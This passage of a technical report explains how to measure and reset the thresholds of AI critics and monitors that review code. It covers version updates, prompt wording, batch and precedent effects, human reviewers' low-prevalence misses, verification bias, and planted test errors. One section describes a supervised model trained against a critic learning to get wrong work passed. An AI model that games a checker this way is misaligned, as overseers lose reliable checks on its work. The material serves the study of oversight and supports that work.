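Guo also removed the scores from the written critiques and had each version rate the other's. Opus 5.5's critiques lowered the acceptance rate by an average of 35 percentage points across the two raters, so part of the shift came from the faults the newer model listed, not from how it turned faults into a rating. When rewritten in neutral language, Opus 5.5's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and Opus 4.6's listed 12. Another model judged that the papers' text supported more than 80% of the weaknesses in each model's critiques.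 Opus 5.5 may be better at finding faults, or it may just mention smaller ones. Comparing the ratings with ICLR's decisions, due on 16 December 2026, should help show which.

Newer versions are not always harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of open models that scored research proposals, and each update had a different effect:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which is mainly a shift in criterion.
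- Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. On a set of test proposals it also separated clean ones from flawed ones much better.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and it separated clean from flawed proposals much less well than version 3.1 did.

The Mistral model's average score rose, so a team that tracked only averages would have concluded that the critic had become more lenient and adjusted the threshold. But no threshold can separate proposals that all have the same score. The model still wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed ones, so the failure was in converting its findings into a score. The scores did not collapse when the same two versions reviewed code, which is a reason for a team to test an update on the kind of work it does.

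*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity changed in all five version updates it tested on essay scoring, again in no consistent direction. Those models ran on a hosted platform where the same model name can later point to different software, so a team that uses such a name can receive an update it did not choose.

### The wording of the prompt

Asking a critic to explain its verdict can change the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested GPT-4o on 164 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. When the model only had to answer yes or no, it rejected 43 of the correct solutions and accepted 4 of the buggy ones. When it also had to explain each rejection and supply a fix, it rejected 120 of the correct solutions and accepted none of the buggy ones. If 2% of solutions were buggy, requiring the explanation and fix would add about 940 false alarms for each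 extra bug caught.

Mistral Small 3.1, by contrast, became more lenient on the same tasks when asked for an explanation. It rejected 31% of the correct solutions instead of 36%, and accepted 15% of the buggy ones instead of 7%. Two of Mahmud's hardware reviewers also rejected correct code less often when they had to trace it step by step before giving a verdict. A team therefore can't predict from the wording alone which way a new prompt will move the criterion.

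Stating the base rate in the prompt is also an unreliable way to control the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on models judging whether a text was written by AI. In five of six model families, the raw models underreacted to a stated share of AI texts, relative to probability theory, while the versions trained further as assistants overreacted. How much the assistant versions reacted also depended on how the share was phrased.

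### Earlier verdicts and past cases

To save money, teams often have a critic review many items in one conversation, where its earlier verdicts remain visible. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on code snippets, forum comments and meals, presenting each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. In code review, the earlier verdicts changed the model's usual answer in 29% of the comparisons. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty, so keeping batches short offers little protection.

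The direction of the effect is less clear. Temkit concludes that a history of mostly "no" verdicts pushes the next one towards "no", but by the paper's definition, the negative scores it reports after such histories mean that "no" became less common. A separate test on two small models also found that "yes" became more likely after either kind of history. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals just after a rejection and 66.6% just after an acceptance, as if each proposal looked better next to a bad one.

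These shifts do not average out over many batches either. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compared a model's verdict on each item seen alone with its majority verdict on that item across fifteen random batches. The two disagreed on 8% to 18% of decisions. Both the earlier verdicts and the text of the neighbouring items contributed to the disagreement, and they recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time.

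Some systems show a model similar past cases to make its decisions consistent. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on borderline refund and claim requests. The model saw three near-copies of each request, and only the decisions recorded for them were changed. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on policies paraphrased from real ones, switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 42 percentage points. When the past cases came from a different request, the switch raised approval by only 9 points.

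The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases came without recorded decisions, the model approved the new request 26 points less often if the near-copies deserved approval than if they deserved denial. The drop was about the same whether human judges thought the new request should be approved (25 points) or denied (23 points), which is the pattern a shift in criterion would produce.

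If a code critic retrieves past reviews and one of them records a false alarm as a real error, the critic may flag similar changes that are correct. Recording those flags without checking them would make the critic more likely to repeat the mistake.

### A supervised model trained against the critic

When developers use a critic to train the model it supervises, the training rewards any work the critic passes, including work that only looks sound. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a faulty checker that accepted any answer containing "python" ended up passing nearly all of the model's wrong answers, although its rule had not changed.

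This is a loss of sensitivity, and it may barely change the number of flags. Suppose training lowers the average score of flawed changes in the running example from 2 to 1, while the scores of sound changes stay the same. At t = 1, the critic then catches 100 errors instead of 168, but the number of flags falls by only 4%, from 1,723 to 1,655. The team might not notice the drop, or might take it as a sign that the coding model has improved. Lowering the threshold to 0 would bring the number of errors caught back to 168, but would raise false alarms from 1,555 to 4,900.

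How quickly this happens with a capable critic is uncertain. Zhang and Yang had proposals revised over six rounds with a judge in the loop, and compared the gains with those from a generic control. They detected no extra gain from the judge, but the comparison covered only 20 pairs and could rule out only fairly large effects. Six rounds of revision also put much less pressure on a critic than a long training run does. OpenAI's advice to use separate critics for training and deployment makes sense here too, because it keeps the deployed critic somewhat independent of the model it checks.

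### People who seldom see an error

The people who read flags and check samples also have a criterion, and it changes when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched simulated baggage. Cutting the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

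*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to report that nothing was there, with a very large standardised shift in criterion (1.8). Their sensitivity showed no clear change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

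Some of this shift is reasonable, since the expected-cost rule also requires stronger evidence when errors are rare. But people may shift their criterion without considering how much harm a miss does.

When a reviewer reads only flagged changes, the share of those changes that are flawed depends on the critic's threshold. In the running example, it is 10% at t = 1 and 31% at t = 2. If the findings carry over from searching images to reading code, a lower threshold would give reviewers more to read and also make them less willing to confirm correct flags.

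Feedback affects the size of the shift and perhaps its direction. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback nearly always confirmed that there had been no target. They also describe classification experiments without feedback in which people shifted the opposite way, widening a category to include milder cases as it became rarer. Code reviewers seldom find out promptly whether a verdict was right, so they might start to overlook real errors or to treat trivial ones as serious.

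The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets. It also increased false alarms, as a lower criterion would.

### Graders who revise their standards

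People who label test items can also change their minds about what counts as an error. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) describes nine practitioners who graded the output of a model that extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs where most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

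The study was small and each session lasted about an hour, so it cannot show whether graders' standards eventually stop changing. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, because the graders were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs.

A change in graders' standards can look like a change in the coding model's work. Suppose the graders in the running example decide that 40 of the 200 serious errors are not serious, and the critic had flagged 34 of those 40. The critic's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay at 84% and 16%. But the measured base rate falls from 2% to 1.6% and precision falls from 10% to 8%, as they would if the coding model had started to make fewer serious errors.

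## Checking and resetting the threshold in use

A team can notice these shifts only if it keeps measuring the critic during use. Records from ordinary work are a poor basis for this, because people check flagged changes far more often than unflagged ones. The records therefore contain nearly all of the critic's hits but few of its misses, and the hit rate looks higher than it is. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

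### Finding the misses

Suppose the team in the running example has raised its threshold to 1.75. The 10,000 changes contain 200 errors. The critic flags 513 changes, and engineers who check the flags find 120 real errors, so its hit rate is 60%. Over the next few weeks, users report 6 more errors in changes that the critic passed. If the team calculates the hit rate from the 126 errors it knows about, it gets 95%. The other 74 errors remain in the product undetected.

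A random check of unflagged changes corrects the estimate. The team draws 600 of the 9,487 unflagged changes and finds 5 errors. Each checked change stands for 9,487 / 600, or 15.8, unflagged ones, so the estimated hit rate is

120 / (120 + 15.8 × 5) = 60%

The team should not add the 6 reported errors, because the sample already represents them.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) develops this design for algorithms that search medical records and gives formulas for the margin of error. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%. Narrowing it to about 10 points either way would take about 2,100 checks. If the critic gives scores, the team can get more precision from the same number of checks by checking a larger share of the changes just below the threshold. Of the 80 misses, 59 score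 between 0.75 and 1.75. Splitting the 600 checks equally between that band and everything below it gives about the same precision as 840 purely random checks. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, such targeting helped little when the scores predicted the misses poorly.

When the check finds few misses, a small change in that number can change the corrected hit rate a lot. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, describe an invented cancer scan given to 500 people. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers, but biopsy only 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find 5. The raw hit rate is 91% and the corrected one is 57%. If those 40 biopsies had found 2 cancers, the corrected rate would have been 77%, and with 1 it would have been 87%. Even if the 600 checks in this report's example found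 no misses, the rule of three would still allow up to 47 misses overall and a hit rate as low as 72%.

If the checkers wrongly call 1% of sound changes flawed, they will report about 6 false misses on top of the 5 real ones, and the estimated hit rate will fall to 41%. A second person should therefore confirm every apparent miss. The team should also record each change's chance of selection when it draws the sample, as *PinSieve* (2026), a system for sorting content by quality, does for the items it passes automatically. The team will need those records to weight the results correctly later.

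### Measures that flatter a critic

A critic that misses many problems can look excellent if only its flags are checked. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labels job advertisements as remote or not. Someone who read a sample of the advertisements labelled "remote" would have found the label almost always right. Yet in some groups where remote work was common, 26% of the advertisements without the label were remote.

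Some published tests of critics have a milder form of the same problem. Somebody had already noticed all 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test, so the true miss rate may be higher than 17%. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known bugs their reviewer found with different amounts of computing. An earlier reviewer had found those bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test cannot count bugs that both versions of the reviewer miss.

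When a measure is based on accepted comments, a critic can score well by rarely commenting. *The Verification Stack* (OpenHands, 2026) defines precision as the share of a review bot's suggestions that developers incorporate, and counts a change with no suggestions as 100% precision. If precision is averaged over changes in this way, the running example's critic at t = 1 would score about 84%, although only 10% of its flags are correct. A critic that never commented would score 100%. OpenHands defines recall as the bot's share of all incorporated suggestions, which leaves out every error that neither the bot nor a person found.

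Approval rates have a similar weakness. A critic that approved every permission prompt in Claude Code would agree with users 97% of the time.

### A routine for checking the critic

The core of the routine is a fixed set of changes whose true state the team knows, for example 200 flawed and 1,000 sound. The team runs the critic on this set after every change of model, prompt or input format, and calculates H, F, d' and c, each with an interval. An approximate variance for d' is

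H(1 − H) / (n₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₀ φ(z(F))²)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flawed and sound items and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The margin of error for c is half the margin for d'. At t = 1 in the running example, this set would give d' to within 0.23 and c to within 0.11. It would detect a fall in d' from 2 to 1.5 about nine times in ten. A set a quarter of the size would detect it only about one time in three.

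A change in severity is easier to detect if the critic gives scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that rescoring 20 essays with the old and new versions of a model was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts it studied. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays.

Two studies show why a team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when to offer a user a hint. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms varied more than threefold across the models. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied small classifiers that read a model's internal state. After updates to the model, the classifiers still ranked inputs well, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms no longer gave that rate.

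Rescoring the fixed set also distinguishes changes in the critic from changes in the work. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), an AI judge repeatedly rescored a fixed set of items that people had labelled. A decline in the supervised system cannot affect those items, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs with a silent version change, and in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter prompt had made the product seem worse.

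However, a fixed set does not show whether the critic handles new kinds of work. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree with people less often simply because the incoming cases change. So the team also needs a regular random sample of current work, both flagged and unflagged.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a sample at Netflix, where AI judges check short texts explaining why a viewer might like a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts. The sample includes texts that the judge passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, and it favours new titles. An alert goes out if the judge's agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. This allows for weeks when the texts are hard to judge, but careless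 raters would also widen the allowed gap and could hide a decline in the judge's performance.

No alert occurred during a five-week trial, so Netflix has not yet tested its response to one in practice. The weekly reading still revealed problems that the agreement scores did not show. For example, some texts compared two stand-up comedy specials that shared surface features but came from very different cultural contexts.

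Between tests, the team should track three cheaper numbers for each class of task:

- the flag rate;
- the override rate, which is the share of flags that people dismiss;
- errors discovered later, traced back to the change that caused them and the critic's verdict on it.

Separate figures matter because an average can hide a serious failure in one category. If the critic's hit rate on the example's 500 high-stakes changes fell from 98% to 50%, its overall hit rate would fall by only 2.4 points. In Li's simulations, a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did.

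Each number needs a limit that triggers an investigation, not an automatic change of threshold. *SIFT* (2026), which detects written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer, suggests acting when the area under the ROC curve falls by more than 0.05 or when people correct more than 30% of flags. In the running example, the first limit corresponds to a fall in d' from 2 to 1.6, which is reasonable. The second would always be exceeded, because about 90% of flags are wrong at the best threshold. A team should therefore set limits around the values it expects from its own critic.

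### Planting known errors in live work

A team can also mix known errors into real work, which tests the people who read the flags as well as the critic. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of 1–4% of passengers' bags. When a security officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. Under EU rules, officers who find too few of the planted images must retrain.

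In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, the largest study of the method, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images, so the planted-image results overstated how well they detect real threats.

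One reason may be that some planted images look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had officers rate 600 planted images. About 34% showed a visible flaw, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on a small purse. The visible flaws explain only a little of the gap. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers estimated that removing badly aligned items would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

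Planted items can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of the rare targets when the researchers added known targets and gave feedback on them, with no clear rise in false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the students improved mainly at finding the kind planted more often. A code team that plants only one kind of error, such as missing input checks, may therefore make its reviewers better at finding that kind and do little for others.

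The airport system in Buser and colleagues' study gave no usable false-alarm rate, so a team should also plant changes it knows are sound. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted items per officer for a rough ranking, and more as average scores approached the maximum. If one flag in 50 is planted and an engineer reads 100 flags a week, reaching 100 planted items takes about a year. Pooling results across the whole team is more practical. The team must ensure that planted errors cannot reach users and exclude them from its counts of real errors.

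### What each change suggests

| What the checks show | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| H and F move in the same direction and d' is steady | The criterion has moved | Move the threshold back |
| F rises and H seems steady | The criterion has moved, if H is near 100% or poorly measured; otherwise d' has fallen | Try a stricter threshold; if H then falls too far, improve the critic |
| d' falls | The critic is worse at telling flawed work from sound | Restore the old version, or improve or replace the critic; recalculate the threshold meanwhile |
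| The flag rate changes while H and F are steady | The share of flawed work has changed | Re-estimate the base rate and recalculate the threshold |
| Results are steady on the fixed set but worse on current work | The work no longer resembles the test set | Add recent work to the set and measure again |
| Only the override rate changes | The readers' standards or workload have changed | Have a second person recheck the dismissed flags before moving the threshold |

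The second row is ambiguous because F can seem to rise alone when H is already near 100%, as it was for the restaurant overseers that Chen and colleagues tested. Raising the threshold a little on the fixed set usually resolves the ambiguity.

When only the criterion has moved, the team can reset the threshold without new examples of errors. It runs the new critic on changes known to be sound and chooses the score that flags the same share of them as before. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested a similar method and found that it worked only when the sound inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold. The method also cannot detect a fall in the hit rate, so the team still has to run the new critic on the known errors.

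### Changing a threshold safely

Before changing anything, the team should check that it isn't reacting to chance. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing after every new item is worse. Li found that a common rolling test of this kind raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on data in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. An imaginary stake starts at 1 and grows when the judge's scores move away from the human labels in the predicted direction. If nothing has changed, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks it. A simpler option is to test on a fixed schedule with a stricter limit. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate per test, a year of weekly tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Zhang and Yang recommend repeating the check on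 a larger set when a result falls close to a limit. One of their results was so close that resampling the test items reversed the verdict about half the time.

The next step is to keep acting on the old threshold while recording what the system would have done under the new one. Only changes on which the two thresholds disagree need checking. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that the disagreements alone do not show which threshold was right, so people have to judge a sample of them, ideally without knowing which threshold flagged each one.

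A silent run cannot show how people will react to more flags, so the team should apply the new threshold to a random tenth of changes first, then half, then all. It should compare how often engineers confirm correct flags under each setting. It should also keep the old configuration ready, as Netflix does with the previous instructions for its judges.

Finally, the team should record the new threshold, the model and prompt versions, the measured H and F, the base rate, and the cost ratio that the threshold implies. Whoever is accountable for that ratio should approve it. Otherwise, a series of small adjustments to reduce the number of flags could produce a threshold that weights a missed serious error no more heavily than a few needless flags, without anyone having decided that it should.

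### A complete reset

Suppose the provider of the running example's critic releases a new version. On the fixed set, the critic now catches 139 of the 200 errors instead of 169, and still wrongly flags 161 of the 1,000 sound changes. Its d' has fallen from 2.0 (interval 1.8 to 2.2) to 1.5 (1.3 to 1.7). The criterion has risen from about 0 to 0.24, although the threshold is the same. In live work, the number of flags barely falls, from 1,748 to 1,718 per 10,000 changes.

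The team repeats the run, gets the same result, and confirms that the newly missed errors are real. It would prefer to return to the old version, but the provider has withdrawn it. A random sample suggests that the base rate is still about 2%, and the team still accepts 50 false alarms to avoid a miss. The formula from the earlier section gives a new threshold of

1.5 / 2 + ln(0.98) / 1.5 = 0.74

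| | Old version, t = 0.99 | New version, t = 0.99 | New version, t = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 200) | 169 | 139 | 155 |
| Errors missed | 31 | 61 | 45 |
| False alarms | 1,579 | 1,579 | 2,261 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 3,141 | 4,629 | 4,487 |
| Implied M / A | 50 | 34 | 50 |

(The costs come from unrounded counts.)

The new threshold recovers only about a tenth of the extra loss. Whether the best threshold rises or falls also depends on the base rate. If only 0.2% of changes were flawed, it would rise from 2.15 to 2.28 instead of falling.

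The silent run produces about 700 extra flags per 10,000 changes, all scoring between 0.74 and 0.99. If the calculation is right, about 16 of them are correct, or 41 false alarms for each extra error caught, which is within the team's limit of 50. The team checks 300 of these flags and expects to find about 7 errors. If it found none, probably fewer than 1% of the extra flags would be correct, and the new threshold would not be worth adopting.

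The staged release then shows whether the engineers can handle the extra flags. If the added work lowers the share of correct flags they confirm from 90% to 80%, they will stop about 124 errors at the new threshold, compared with 125 at the old one, despite reading 700 more flags. The base rate is also uncertain. If the team estimated it from 400 changes, as in the earlier example, it could be anywhere from 1.0% to 3.9%. The best threshold could then be anywhere from 1.2 down to 0.3, a range that includes the old setting of 0.99.

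A team with spare reviewing time could reasonably adopt a threshold of 0.74. A team whose engineers are already struggling with 1,718 flags should stay at 0.99, record that this threshold now implies a miss is only 34 times as bad as a false alarm, and work on giving the critic more context or finding a better critic. Restoring d' to 2 would lower the weighted total of misses and false alarms by about 1,490, roughly ten times as much as moving the threshold would.
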